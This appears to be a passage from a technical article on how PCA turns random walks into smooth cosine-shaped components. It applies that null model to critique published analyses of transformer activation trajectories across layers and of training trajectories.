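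Dewage and colleagues conclude that the components below the edge are not pure noise and treat the edge as an approximate diagnostic. Their comparison matched the number of components but not their size, so some of the greater damage from removing large components is to be expected. The results concern weights rather than activations, but they are evidence against assuming that a network doesn't use the components below a noise edge.

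A component can also be far above the edge without representing anything about the content of the text. Massive activations, pooled prompt formats and differences in text length can all produce such a component. A component above the edge is evidence of correlation or unequal variance, but identifying the cause requires other evidence.

Calling the directions above the edge "causal" requires still stronger evidence. Ettori reports that compressed networks keep their accuracy, but the method retrains the network as it removes directions, so the network can adapt to those that remain. The preserved accuracy shows that a smaller network can learn the task, but it doesn't establish that the original network relied on the directions above the edge. A more direct test would compare these directions with other sets of the same size before any retraining.

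## Why a random walk yields sinusoidal components

PCA can also give misleading results on random data when the rows are ordered, as in a trajectory. A simple example is a random walk, in which each point is the previous one plus an independent random step. PCA can make a random walk look like a smooth, directed path even though it has no destination.

The curves become smoother as the number of dimensions grows. In five dimensions, a plot of PC1 against PC2 wanders much as one would expect of a random walk. With 250 points in 25 dimensions, the path already looks orderly, and in 500 dimensions it is a smooth arc that crosses the plot and turns once. Plotting PC1 against PC3 or PC4 gives equally smooth curves with more turns. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (hardmath123, 2020) provides a short program that draws such curves from 200 random steps in 1,024 dimensions.

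### Where the smoothness comes from

Each coordinate of the walk is a jagged one-dimensional random walk, but most of its variance comes from slow movement. Averaged over the coordinates, about 61% of the variance follows half a cosine wave, which runs from trough to crest in coordinates that happen to drift up and from crest to trough in those that drift down.

PC1 is a weighted sum of the coordinates, and each weight has the size and sign of the half-wave in that coordinate. Coordinates that drifted down get a negative weight, which flips them, so all the half-waves add up. The jagged parts are not aligned this way, so they mostly cancel. Too much jaggedness remains with five coordinates, but very little with 500.

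### The Gram matrix of a random walk

The exact shapes follow from the Gram matrix. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the points of the walk and b₁, …, bₙ₋₁ the steps between them, in units that make the expected squared length of a step equal to 1. If the steps favor no direction, two of them have an inner product of typical size 1/√d in d dimensions, or 1/64 when d is 4,096. With many more dimensions than steps, the steps are therefore almost perpendicular. Treating them as exactly perpendicular gives

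BBᵀ = I,

where the rows of B are the steps. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between points s and t is then |s − t|.

Let D be the matrix that subtracts each row from the next, so that DX = B. Centering moves every point by the same amount and leaves the differences alone, so DX_c = B too. D sends only constant columns to zero, and the columns of X_c contain no constant part. The pseudo-inverse D⁺, which undoes D on everything except constants, therefore recovers the centered points:

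X_c = D⁺B.

The centered Gram matrix is

K = X_cX_cᵀ = D⁺BBᵀ(D⁺)ᵀ = (DᵀD)⁺.

The random steps no longer appear in the expression, which is now the pseudo-inverse of a fixed matrix, L = DᵀD. L has 1, 2, 2, …, 2, 1 on its diagonal and −1 in the positions next to the diagonal. It is the Laplacian of a path graph, a chain of n nodes in which each node connects to the next.

To find the eigenvectors of L, try u_t = cos(ω(t − ½)). Away from the ends, L acts by

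(Lu)_t = 2u_t − u_{t−1} − u_{t+1} = (2 − 2cos ω)u_t,

because cos(a − ω) + cos(a + ω) = 2 cos a cos ω. At the first point, L gives u₁ − u₂. This agrees with the same formula because the cosine is symmetric about t = ½, which makes u₀ equal to u₁. The last point needs uₙ₊₁ = uₙ, and this holds when ω = πk/n for a whole number k. The eigenvectors of both L and K are therefore

cos(πk(t − ½)/n), for k = 1, …, n − 1.

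The eigenvalues of L are 2 − 2cos(πk/n) = 4 sin²(πk/2n). Those of K are the reciprocals:

κ_k = 1/(4 sin²(πk/2n)).

Their sum is the total squared distance of the points from their mean, which equals the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of points, divided by n. For the walk this is

(1/n) Σ_{s<t} (t − s) = (n² − 1)/6.

For a long walk, sin(πk/2n) is close to πk/2n for the leading components, so component k's share of this total approaches

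6/(π²k²).

### A walk with 32 points

Suppose a model has 32 blocks and someone records the residual stream after each one. If every block added an unrelated random vector, PCA on the 32 points would give these results:

| Component | Eigenvalue of K | Share with 32 points | Share in a very long walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 103.8 | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| PC2 | 26.0 | 15.3% | 15.2% |
| PC3 | 11.6 | 6.8% | 6.8% |
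| PC4 | 6.6 | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| PC5 | 4.2 | 2.5% | 2.4% |

Three components explain 83% of the variance, and two are enough to pass the common 70% cut-off. The participation ratio is 2.5, regardless of the walk's length or number of dimensions. The 31 steps between the points all go in different directions, so the process is not low-dimensional, although these numbers would look like strong evidence that it is.

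Economists have found the same problem in economic data. *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (Onatski and Wang, 2024) describes how Harald Uhlig checked a study that had extracted common factors from 245 quarterly economic series. Uhlig simulated unrelated series that changed as slowly as the real ones. Their components explained a share of the variance so close to that of the real series that he first suspected a bug in his code. *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) showed that the usual statistical criteria for choosing the number of factors don't catch this error, because they also indicate a few factors when there are none.

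### Lissajous curves and how they mislead

The score of point t on component k is

√(2κ_k/n) cos(πk(t − ½)/n),

so PC1 traces half a wave over the whole walk, PC2 a full wave and PC3 one and a half. For the leading components, the height of the wave is close to √(2n)/(πk). Two sinusoids of different frequency plotted against each other draw a Lissajous curve. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the curve for PC1 and PC2 is an arc of a parabola. PC1 and PC3 give a cubic.

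Several features of these curves are easy to over-interpret, such as the turning point of the parabola, which always falls halfway through the walk. If the points were layers, PC2 would appear to track something that builds up until the middle of the network and then fades. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns about such turning points in PCA of training runs and relies on separate evidence before interpreting its own.

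PC1 also seems to show a sudden transition. In a walk of 32 points, the middle step covers about ten times as much of PC1 as the first or last step, although every step has the same length in the full space. A cosine is flat at its crest and trough and steep in between, so any long random walk appears to start slowly, change quickly and then slow down again.

A plot of PC2 against PC3 contains a loop. With 32 points, the path crosses itself near points 6 and 27, so the walk appears to return to an earlier state. But these points are about 21 steps apart along the walk, so the distance between them in the full space is about √21 ≈ 4.6 step lengths, not much less than the 5.6 between the two ends of the walk.

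Every walk produces nearly the same curves, apart from arbitrary reflections, but its principal components point in different directions. PC1 is a weighted sum of the particular steps the walk took, so a second walk has an unrelated PC1. In 4,096 dimensions, the two would typically be about 89 degrees apart. *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (Moore and Ahmed, 2017) found something similar within a single walk. When the components computed from the first half of a 100-dimensional walk were applied to the second half, most of PC1's dominance disappeared.

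### Who derived the result

Researchers in several fields found the pattern independently. *Covariance analysis*, a manual page for the molecular simulation program GROMACS, recommends checking how closely components match cosines, because random diffusion produces cosine components too. In *Random walk as a null model for high-dimensional morphometrics of fossil series*, Bookstein (2012) described the geometry that random walks share in principal components and warned that it misleads researchers studying how species changed over time.

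Moore and Ahmed used the path-graph calculation in a study of influenza. Earlier researchers had mapped strains of the H3N2 virus according to how well antibodies against one strain worked on another, and found that maps with more than five dimensions fitted no better. Moore and Ahmed simulated a random walk in 100 dimensions and found that a two-dimensional map reproduced its distances equally well. Squared distance grows in proportion to the number of steps in a high-dimensional walk, but erratically in a low-dimensional one. They found that the growth in the influenza data was too regular for a random walk in fewer than about ten dimensions.

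Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) brought the result to machine learning in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. They showed that the projected paths are Lissajous curves and extended the theory to several other kinds of walk. In their simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the scores on the first five components generally differed from the predicted cosines by less than the thickness of the plotted lines.

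Their formula for the shares is correct, but they derive it indirectly. They divide each eigenvalue by n(n + 1)/2, which is the sum of the eigenvalues before centering and about three times too large. This would give shares of 2/(π²k²), which add up to only a third. They then require the shares to add up to 1, which restores the missing factor of three. They also call the trace in Moore and Ahmed's paper, (n² − 1)/6, an error, but it is correct for centered data.

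By the formula, the first two components hold 60.8% + 15.2% = 76% of the variance, slightly less than the figure of about 80% given in both papers. Their statement that 12 components hold 95% is correct.

### How many dimensions the walk needs

The derivation assumed many more dimensions than steps, and Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein state a similar condition. The leading components need much less. To see why, write the centered walk exactly, without assuming that the steps are perpendicular:

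X_c = Σ_k √κ_k u_k g_kᵀ, with g_k = √(2/n) Σ_t sin(πkt/n) b_t.

Here u_k is the k-th cosine, scaled to length 1, and g_k is a weighted sum of the steps (up to an arbitrary sign). If the vectors g₁, g₂, … are perpendicular and equally long, the cosines are exactly the principal components. Since the squared weights in each g_k add up to 1, each g_k varies like a single step. The cosine of the angle between two of them has a typical size of

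1/√(participation ratio of the steps' covariance),

and the number of steps does not appear in it.

If the steps spread evenly over 100 dimensions, this is 0.1. PC1 and PC2 then mix by only about 4 degrees, and PC1's share varies by about 4 percentage points from one walk to the next, even if the walk has a million steps. Moore and Ahmed's simulations fit this account, since the spread in PC1's share shrank as they added dimensions but did not depend on the length of the walk.

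Onatski and Wang proved a general version in which the number of dimensions and the number of time points can grow at any relative rate, as long as the total variance of the steps becomes large compared with their variance in any single direction. In simulations in which most coordinates had some tendency to return to their mean, PC1's share typically differed from the theoretical value by about 23% of that value with 20 dimensions, 11% with 100 and 4% with 1,000. Increasing the number of time points from 20 to 1,000 had little effect on this error.

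Having many coordinates is therefore not enough to produce smooth components if the steps lie in only a few directions. A 4,096-dimensional residual stream whose updates all lay in the same five directions would behave like the five-dimensional walk, and its plot would be jagged. A smooth cosine in a PCA plot suggests that the updates spread over many directions, although a dominant PC1 seems to indicate nearly the opposite.

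### Drift, momentum and other departures from a pure walk

Real trajectories are rarely pure random walks. The table gives approximate shares for several departures from a pure random walk, each with 32 points and steps spread over a very large number of dimensions.

| Kind of walk | PC1 | PC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure random walk | 61% | 15% |
| Constant drift, a quarter as long as a random step | 80% | 8% |
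| Momentum, keeping half of the previous step | 68% | 16% |
| Weak pull toward a center (3% per step) | 52% | 18% |
| Walk that must end where it began | 30% | 30% |

Drift is a fixed vector m added to every step. It contributes n(n² − 1)‖m‖²/12 to the total squared distance from the mean, which is n‖m‖²/2 times the contribution of the random steps. Because this ratio grows with n, a drift too small to notice in any single step can dominate a long trajectory. With 32 points, a drift a quarter as long as a random step accounts for half of the total.

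PC1 has almost the same shape with drift as without it, because a straight line over time and half a cosine have a correlation of 0.993. The evidence for drift is mainly in PC1's larger share of the variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that PC1 aligns with the drift direction if the walk is long enough. PC2 still traces a full wave, because that wave is symmetric about the midpoint and therefore uncorrelated with a straight line.

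With momentum, each step retains a fraction γ of the previous one. The eigenvalues become approximately

κ_k/((1 − γ)² + 4γ sin²(πk/2n)).

Momentum smooths out quick changes, which shifts variance toward the leading components. The effect disappears in walks much longer than 1/(1 − γ) steps, because the slow waves then average over many independent changes of direction, and the kth component's share of variance returns to 6/(π²k²).

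A walk with a restoring pull, known as an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, loses a fraction α of its distance from a center at every step before adding a new random step. Its eigenvalues are roughly

1/(α² + 4(1 − α) sin²(πk/2n)).

Waves with πk/n well above α have the same variance as in a pure walk, but the slowest waves have less. If α is large, all the eigenvalues are nearly equal and the rows are close to independent draws. In Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's simulations of 1,000 steps, the curves were indistinguishable from those of a pure walk at α = 0.0001, began to deviate at 0.001 and were unrecognizable at 0.1.

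The waves persist over a wide range of pulls. When Onatski and Wang gave each coordinate a different pull, with αn spread evenly between 0 and 10, the first three components still looked like cosines and PC1 still explained 38% of the variance. Removing trends beforehand doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022) replace each economic series with the errors of a two-year forecast. For a monthly random walk, each error is the sum of the latest 24 steps, so neighboring errors share 23 steps. They caution that false factors can still appear in short samples, and for those they recommend forecasting one year or one month ahead.

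A walk that must end where it began has no overall drift, so the half-wave is impossible. Its components come in pairs, a sine and a cosine with a whole number of periods and equal variance, and PC1 against PC2 is a circle. A circle in a PCA plot can therefore arise from nothing more than random steps and a constraint that the path should close. (Data with smooth or periodic similarities produce circles for a related reason.)

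### Steps of unequal length

If step t has length s_t, the same derivation gives the Laplacian of a path graph whose links have weights 1/s_t². The components are no longer exact cosines, but they keep the same pattern of turns. Whatever the step lengths, PC1 still moves in one direction throughout, and component k still crosses zero exactly k times. Finding this pattern in a trajectory shows only that its steps are nearly perpendicular.

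If the steps shrink over time, the projected curves have long tails at the start, where the walk moves fastest. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a linear model on synthetic data, measured how fast its updates shrank, and simulated a random walk whose steps shrank at the same rate. The walk's projected curves looked very similar to the model's.

Unequal steps also change the expected number of components. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), which compresses text into a small number of vectors and examines the resulting trajectories, therefore compared each trajectory with random walks that had the same step lengths in shuffled order. For a model with 135 million parameters, the real trajectories needed 13.1 components on average to explain 99% of the variance, and the random walks needed 14.7. Random steps would thus produce most of the apparent low dimensionality. For Llama-3.1-8B, the real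 trajectories needed 82.8 components and the random walks 51.3. A real trajectory can need more components than a comparable random walk if, for example, later steps partly undo earlier ones.

### One dominant step, or many walks

The wave pattern breaks down when one step is much longer than the rest. Suppose the middle step of the 32-point walk is ten times as long as the others. PC1 then holds about 91% of the variance and separates the first 16 points from the last 16, with little movement inside either group. The walk now amounts to two pooled groups with different means, and the earlier formula p(1 − p)‖δ‖² gives most of the variance. PC2 and PC3 describe the movement within the two halves and hold about 3% each, so PCA may return any mixture of them. A massive activation that appears in a single layer would have this effect on the first token's trajectory.

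Pooling many independent walks also removes the pattern. If 100 walks of 32 points start at the same place in a very high-dimensional space, steps from different walks are perpendicular, so the slowest wave of each walk adds a separate component. About 100 components then hold roughly 0.8% of the variance each, whereas for a single walk the first component holds 61%. Because the 100 variances are nearly equal, a plot of PC1 against PC2 mixes arbitrary walks and shows no clean curve.

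Waves reappear if the walks share part of each step. For example, if a random step common to all 100 walks contributes a fifth of each step's squared length, PC1 follows the half-wave of the shared walk. It explains about 5% of the variance, several times more than any component that belongs to a single walk.

Unlike pooling, averaging the 100 independent walks point by point produces another random walk, with steps a tenth as long. The share of variance each component explains doesn't depend on the overall scale, so PC1 is back at 61%. Averaging a trajectory over thousands of inputs therefore doesn't remove the sinusoids, even though the result looks more reliable than a single trajectory.

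### The comparison with ResNet-50

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein wanted to explain plots of network training, so they compared their theory with the path a network's parameters take. They trained ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, for 150,000 steps. PCA on that many parameters was impractical, so they first projected them onto 30,000 random dimensions. They then ran PCA separately on 1,500 steps from the start, the middle and the end of training, and on every hundredth step of the whole run.

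The components' shares of the variance mostly matched those of a random walk, except that PC1's share was larger, especially at the end of training. In the middle of training, the projected curves looked almost the same as a simulated walk's. The ends of the parabola turned slightly outward, which the researchers attribute to long stretches of steady movement in one direction. A random walk with drift therefore describes the leading components well.

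Early in training, a linear model trained on small images followed a more directed path than a random walk. By the middle of training, the variance was spread more evenly over the components after PC1, as in a random walk with a restoring pull. The later components eventually looked like noise, as expected for a model that has nearly converged and is fluctuating around a minimum.

ResNet-50 reached 71% accuracy on images it had not trained on, so it learned something useful even though its training trajectory matches a random walk under PCA. PCA of a trajectory depends only on the inner products between its steps, and useful updates can be as close to perpendicular as useless ones. The sinusoids can therefore appear whether or not a network is learning, and telling the two cases apart requires information about what the steps do to the network.

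## Curved paths across layers and over training in real networks

Each transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, and each training update adds a change to the current weights, so the path of activations across layers and the path of weights over training are both running sums. Even if the steps are unrelated, PCA of either path should give roughly the cosines of a random walk, so a published trajectory is informative only where it departs from that pattern.

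### The default picture across layers

If 32 layers each add a vector of the same length, and these vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other, the PC1 score increases with depth and the PC2 score peaks in the middle layers, even though the added vectors are unrelated.

PC2 turns roughly halfway along the total length of the path, so the turn comes after the middle layer if the steps get longer with depth. If the step length increases evenly until the last step is three times as long as the first, PC2 turns at about layer 20 of 32. A turn at 60% of the depth is therefore weak evidence that the network switches from one kind of processing to another there.

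### A curved path through Llama 3.1 8B

*Transformer Dynamics* reports a curved path of this kind. The researchers recorded the last token's residual stream before the attention layer and before the MLP in each of the 32 blocks, giving 64 points per text. They pooled the points from 1,000 Wikipedia passages, subtracted a single mean and ran PCA. The passages followed much the same curve in the plane of PC1 and PC2, which the researchers took as a sign of structured computation. They did not compare the curve with a random walk. PCA can also turn a random walk into a smooth, bent curve, so those two features are weak evidence of structured computation.

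They also found that early layers needed more components than later ones. Pooling the layers may explain this, because activations grow with depth and the largest ones have the most influence on shared components. Rescaling the layers doesn't fully solve the problem. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (Quemy, 2026) scaled every layer of Pythia-160M to the same size before fitting shared components. The first 16 components still explained only 12% of the variance at the embedding, compared with 79% in the middle of the network.

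Several results in *Transformer Dynamics* don't depend on PCA. Across texts, the value of a coordinate at one recorded point had a correlation above 0.8 with its value at the next, even in the earliest layers, and the correlation rose with depth. The researchers found this unexpected because the residual stream has no preferred axes. But a running sum behaves this way along any axis. After t independent steps of equal size, starting from zero, the correlation with the next point is

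√(t/(t + 1)),

which rises from 0.71 after one step to 0.99 after 60. The cosine similarity between successive activations follows the same formula in many dimensions, and it rose in Llama too. The steps themselves grew longer, most steeply in the last third of the network, which an equal-step walk would not predict.

The researchers also plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change from point to point. The curves made 10.7 full rotations on average, compared with about zero when the layer order was random. The researchers said the curves resembled unstable periodic orbits.

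A random walk produces almost the same number. Where the gradient is positive the value is rising, so the curve moves right in the upper half of the plot and left in the lower half. Any jagged series therefore tends to circle clockwise. For independent Gaussian steps, with the gradient taken as half the difference between a point's two neighbors, the direction of travel turns by an average of 1/(4√2) of a circle at each point. A series of 64 points has 62 such turns, so the expected total is

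62/(4√2) ≈ 11 rotations.

Shuffling the values removes the rotation if each value keeps its original gradient, because the gradient no longer predicts where the curve goes next. The shuffled control therefore rules out randomly ordered points as the cause of the rotation, but a random walk would still be enough to explain it.

### Moving an activation to another point

The same researchers ran an experiment that could distinguish Llama from a random walk. They laid a grid, usually 10 by 10, over the plane of PC1 and PC2 and replaced the activation at a chosen layer with the one corresponding to a grid point. They then followed the path through the next 12 recorded points. If the layers' updates didn't depend on the activation, the displaced path would run parallel to the original.

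Paths displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 ended up closer to the original than paths displaced at layers 0 and 31. The researchers concluded that the network may correct its own errors. This evidence doesn't depend on the shape of the curve, but it is limited. The researchers used a single prompt and kept only two coordinates plus the overall mean in each new activation. This removed everything specific to the prompt from the other 4,094 dimensions, so the later layers received a very unusual input. Paths displaced at layer 31 also had almost no network left in which to recover.

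The results also only partly match the researchers' summary that the attractor-like behavior occurs in the lower layers, because paths that started from new points at layer 0 often ended far from the original. Showing a pull toward the original path would require measuring the distance between the two paths in all 4,096 dimensions and checking whether it shrinks from layer to layer. A smaller final distance for some starting layers than for others isn't enough. The researchers suggest adding noise, or swapping in activations from other texts, as more realistic tests.

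### What a shared path rules out

The common curve in Llama is still evidence of something. To see what, write the step that text p takes at layer t as

a_t + r_{p,t},

where a_t is the same for every text and r_{p,t} is specific to one. If the shared part were zero and every text took its own random walk, the texts would move in unrelated directions. Averaging 1,000 texts would then shrink the steps by a factor of about 32. A common path of substantial size rules this out.

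A curve that persists after averaging over texts can still come from a single fixed sequence of unrelated updates. Suppose that each block adds a constant vector, the same for every text, and that these vectors are nearly perpendicular and equally long. All texts then follow parallel paths from their different embeddings, and averaging over texts leaves the steps unchanged. The average path has the same Gram matrix as a random walk, so PCA returns the same cosines. The result is reproducible across texts even if the vectors were drawn at random, because every text gets the same draw.

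The shared part can also be small. Suppose it makes up a tenth of the squared length of each step, the rest is random and specific to each text, and all 1,000 texts start at the same point. The shared part then accounts for more than 99% of the squared length of the steps in the average path. With 32 points per text and 4,096 dimensions, PC1 of the pooled data explains only about 2% of the variance, yet individual texts typically deviate from the shared PC1 curve by no more than about a tenth of its height. A plot of 1,000 nearly identical curves can therefore leave out most of the change in each text's activations.

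Quemy tested the fixed-sequence explanation. For each word or word piece in the vocabulary, he averaged the residual stream over all positions where that token came next, at 13 depths of Pythia-160M, which gave 25,268 trajectories. In the fixed-sequence model, every token takes the same average step at a given layer, plus noise. The alternative model predicted each step from the steps of the 64 tokens with the most similar activations. On tokens held out from the fitting, the alternative predicted steps better at all 12 transitions and explained 54% to 96% of their variance. The updates therefore depend on the current activation. Stretching every activation by the same factor would also make steps predictable, so this dependence could be simple.

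A simulation by Quemy gave further evidence that the steps between layers are not independent. When Quemy drew fresh noise at every layer, the simulated tokens were too close together, and their spread before the final step was 0.45 to 0.91 times that of real tokens. When each simulated token kept the sequence of prediction errors from one real token, the spread was 0.93 to 1.19 times the real spread. A real token's deviations from the predicted path therefore tend to persist across layers instead of averaging out.

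These results concern averages, which hide much of what individual contexts do. For the averaged trajectories, a linear map plus a constant explained 57% to 91% of the variance in the steps, and a nonlinear map added at most about 3 percentage points. The nonlinear share was larger for individual activations, with a median of 17%, compared with about 3% for the averages. Projection onto the leading 16 components also made a simulated process look nonlinear, even though it was linear in the full 768 dimensions apart from a constant and noise. This simulation reproduced 88% of the apparent advantage of a nonlinear model.

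### One early jump

A single very long early step divides the trajectory into two groups of points, as a long middle step does in a random walk. If a step of length 100 follows the fourth of 32 points and every other step has length 1, the long step contributes 35,000 to the total squared distance from the mean, by the formula for pooled groups, and the other steps together contribute about 170. PC1 is then nearly a step function, with scores of about −87.5 for the first four points and 12.5 for the remaining 28. If a late layer removes the large vector that the long step added, PC1 has a plateau in the middle layers.

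*Transformer Dynamics* uses data from the last token, so it largely avoids the jump that a massive activation causes in the first token's trajectory. Averaging over all tokens doesn't remove the jump, which can still be larger than everything else in the average. The plateau would then look like a long middle phase of processing, although it describes the state of only one token.

### Turning angles in the full space

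Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, avoided projection artifacts by measuring in the full activation space and using PCA only for illustration. Their 150 short prompts covered categories (such as animals and vehicles), small changes of wording, analogies, multi-step reasoning and ambiguous words. For each layer of GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B, they averaged the residual stream over the prompt's tokens.

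In a random walk in many dimensions, the angle between successive steps should be about 90 degrees, because unrelated steps are nearly perpendicular. The reported averages were 41 to 48 degrees for reasoning prompts and 15 to 18 degrees for small changes of wording. Taken at face value, these paths are much straighter than random walks, and the reasoning paths bend more than the others.

The shuffled-layer control can't establish the first of these conclusions. Successive steps between randomly ordered points tend to double back, with a typical angle of about 120 degrees, so even a random walk, at 90 degrees, would look unusually straight by comparison. A random walk doesn't predict the difference between reasoning prompts and changes of wording, but prompt length could contribute to it. The first token makes up a larger part of the average in a short prompt, and its massive activation could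 straighten or bend the path. The researchers' control with randomly initialized networks doesn't address this, because massive activations arise in training.

Pandey and colleagues also found that prompts from the same category moved closer together in the middle and late layers, relative to prompts from other categories. Their index of this effect peaked at 0.41 to 0.58, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 when they assigned the categories at random. This is evidence that the later layers group prompts by category, but it doesn't establish that those layers pull activations toward an attractor, since nobody displaced the activations to see whether they returned. The researchers acknowledge that all their findings are observational.

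Some of the numbers need replication. The similarity between neighboring layers of GPT-2 was reportedly 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle of the network, but it should have been close to 1 if the average included the first token's massive activation. For ambiguous words such as "bank", the distance between activations in two different contexts reportedly grew 5.6-fold by the last layer, but the plot's caption gives a ratio of 6.5 from "mock data".

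### Random walks with the same step lengths

*Progressive Cramming* includes the comparison that the layer studies lack, although its trajectories follow increasing lengths of text instead of layers. The researchers kept a language model fixed and optimized one input vector until the model could reproduce a text's first token from it. They then adjusted the vector to reproduce the first two tokens, the first three and so on. These successive vectors form the trajectory. In the main experiments, 30 to 100 components explained 99% of its variance, in spaces of 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions.

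Even a very long random walk with equal steps needs only about 61 components to explain 99% of the variance, so this result doesn't by itself show low dimensionality. For a closer comparison, the table uses random walks with the same step lengths in shuffled order.

| Model | Average number of points | Components for 99%, real | Components for 99%, random walk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 38 | 13.1 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
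| SmolLM2-360M | 53 | 15.3 | 18.3 | 0.84 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 335 | 33.2 | 40.6 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,438 | 82.8 | 51.3 | 1.61 |

All three smaller models need slightly fewer components than their random walks, whereas Llama needs about 1.6 times as many as its own. The researchers interpret the excess as organized movement into new directions. A pull toward a fixed point could also explain it, because it weakens the slow waves that dominate a random walk. Over 1,438 steps, a pull of about 0.2% per step would raise the number of components by roughly the same factor. The optimizer, AdamW, can apply such a pull through weight decay, which shrinks the vector slightly at each update.

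A second comparison kept the real step vectors but shuffled their order before adding them up. This preserves the length and direction of every step, so any difference from the real trajectory must come from the order. The researchers measured whether steps tended to follow others of similar length. The correlation between successive step lengths was about zero in the two smallest models, 0.11 in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.44 in Llama. In order of model size, the correlation exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled trajectories for 10%, 12%, 60% and 100% of texts. The larger models' trajectories thus alternate between runs of short steps and runs of long ones, which independent steps would not produce.

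Part of the trend with model size may reflect statistical power, because longer trajectories make a weak correlation easier to detect. When the researchers measured each step by the number of optimization updates it took, the correlation rose only from 0.16 in the smallest model to 0.29 in Llama, but the proportion of texts above the 95th percentile rose from 38% to 100%.

The number of components also depends on how finely the trajectory is divided. In SmolLM2-1.7B, adding one token at a time gave 33.2 components, and adding 128 at a time gave 2.4, although the final vectors reproduced about 335 tokens in both cases. The second trajectory had too few points to need many components.

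A low-dimensional trajectory does not mean that good solutions lie in a low-dimensional region. Runs that started from the same vector but used different learning rates reached equally good solutions while moving in largely unrelated directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.04 and 0.24. In Llama, the components that explain 99% of the variance were not enough to reproduce the text almost perfectly.

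### Why 50% in 40 components is not comparable with 61% in one

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded the final-layer activation at the end of each sentence as models reasoned in writing. They collected about 9,800 trajectories with 40,000 steps from eight models, and 40 principal components explained about half the variance.

The 50% pools trajectories from different questions, so it isn't directly comparable to the 61% that PC1 alone holds in a single long random walk. The reasoning trajectories averaged only about four steps, and a single random walk of that length has 65% of its variance on PC1 and none beyond PC4. Pooling adds the differences between questions, which can be much larger than the movement within any one answer. The eight models also have activations of different dimensions, so the 50% presumably summarizes separate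 analyses.

A fair comparison would pool random walks too. If 9,800 unrelated walks spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, their first 40 components would hold less than 3% of the variance. The observed 50% is far higher, but this may have nothing to do with reasoning, because Delisle and Tan found that ordinary text activations are also concentrated, even outside PC1. The share also varies between data sets. In a second data set, which had about 3,000 longer trajectories from two models responding to misinformation, 40 components held about 87%.

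The stronger evidence against a random walk comes from a prediction test. Carson and Reisizadeh fitted a model that switches among four modes, each with its own linear rule for the next step. It explained 74% of the variance in held-out activations. When they replaced each rule with a constant step, which made the model a random walk with switching drift, the figure fell to 35%. The next step therefore depends on the current activation. A general tendency to return to an average would alone produce this dependence, so the result doesn't establish that the four modes are distinct kinds of reasoning.

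### A turning point in training

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* is a careful example of how to treat a bend in a training trajectory. The researchers trained 24 small transformers to predict numbers from examples in the prompt. A hidden rule, called a task, generated the examples in each prompt. The number of training tasks ranged from one to 32,768 across the networks, except for the last network, which had an unlimited supply. A network could learn a general method that works for new tasks, or a specialized one that works better on the training tasks but worse on others.

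The researchers applied PCA to the networks' outputs. At each of 2,203 checkpoints, they recorded 16 predictions on each of 512 test sequences, giving 8,192 numbers per row. They then pooled the rows from all 24 networks. The first two components explained 27.5% of the variance, but this figure also comes from pooled data, so it can't be compared with the figure for a single walk. With intermediate numbers of tasks, the path bent toward the general method before turning toward the specialized one.

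A random walk also bends, so the researchers accepted this turning point only because it matched a separate measurement. Each network's error on new tasks fell as the network approached the general method and rose as it specialized. The error was lowest at the turn in PC2, which came at step 2,570 for the network with 16 tasks and at step 14,700 for the one with 128. Both networks had checkpoints at the same steps, so random walks with similar step lengths would have turned at the same time.

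Two further checks support the interpretation. The researchers calculated the outputs of the two ideal methods and placed them in the plot without using them to fit the components. They also measured the distance between each network's outputs and those of the ideal methods in the full output space, and found that networks with intermediate numbers of tasks were close to the general method at the turning point.

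The shape of the curves nevertheless depended on the choice of checkpoints. The main analysis combined evenly spaced checkpoints with others that were densest early in training. Using only the evenly spaced ones gave noticeably different curves, because a larger proportion of the rows then came from late training. Because the exact shape of the curves partly reflects when the researchers saved the network, the evidence for the change of method is the agreement with the error on new tasks.

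### Is PC1 a clock of development?

The same researchers suggest that PC1 of a training trajectory usually measures "development time", or how far a network has progressed rather than how many updates it has received. A network's PC1 score would then stay constant when learning stalls and change quickly when the network changes quickly. Their evidence is that each network's PC1 score closely followed its error on the task all the networks shared.

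This is a conjecture, and the correlation only weakly supports it because the same outputs determine both quantities. Training moves a network's predictions closer to the correct answers. If PC1 points roughly along that movement, the squared error must fall as the PC1 score changes. Even without this link, two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate.

Random walks also show that PC1 can look like a clock even when nothing develops. The steep middle of the half cosine would look like a period of rapid development. PC1 doesn't always move in one direction, since a path that returns to its starting point can trace a full wave. The conjecture would gain support if networks trained at different speeds acquired the same abilities at the same PC1 scores, with abilities measured on inputs not used in the PCA.

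## Circles and waves from smooth or symmetric data

A random walk produces sinusoidal components because the distance between two of its points depends only on how many steps separate them. Data that don't form a path can also have this property. A network may have similar activations for two months because they are close in the calendar, or for two years because they are close in history. If the similarity of two items depends only on the distance between them along some scale, the data have translation symmetry, and PCA returns components that are waves along that scale.

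### Why symmetry produces waves

The calculation is simplest for a closed scale, on which the last item is next to the first. Place n items at equal spacing around a ring and let the Gram matrix entry for items s and t be c(s − t), where c(r) = c(−r) and distances wrap around. Each row of this matrix is the row above it shifted by one place. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. Now apply it to a wave with k full periods around the ring, u_t = cos(2πkt/n):

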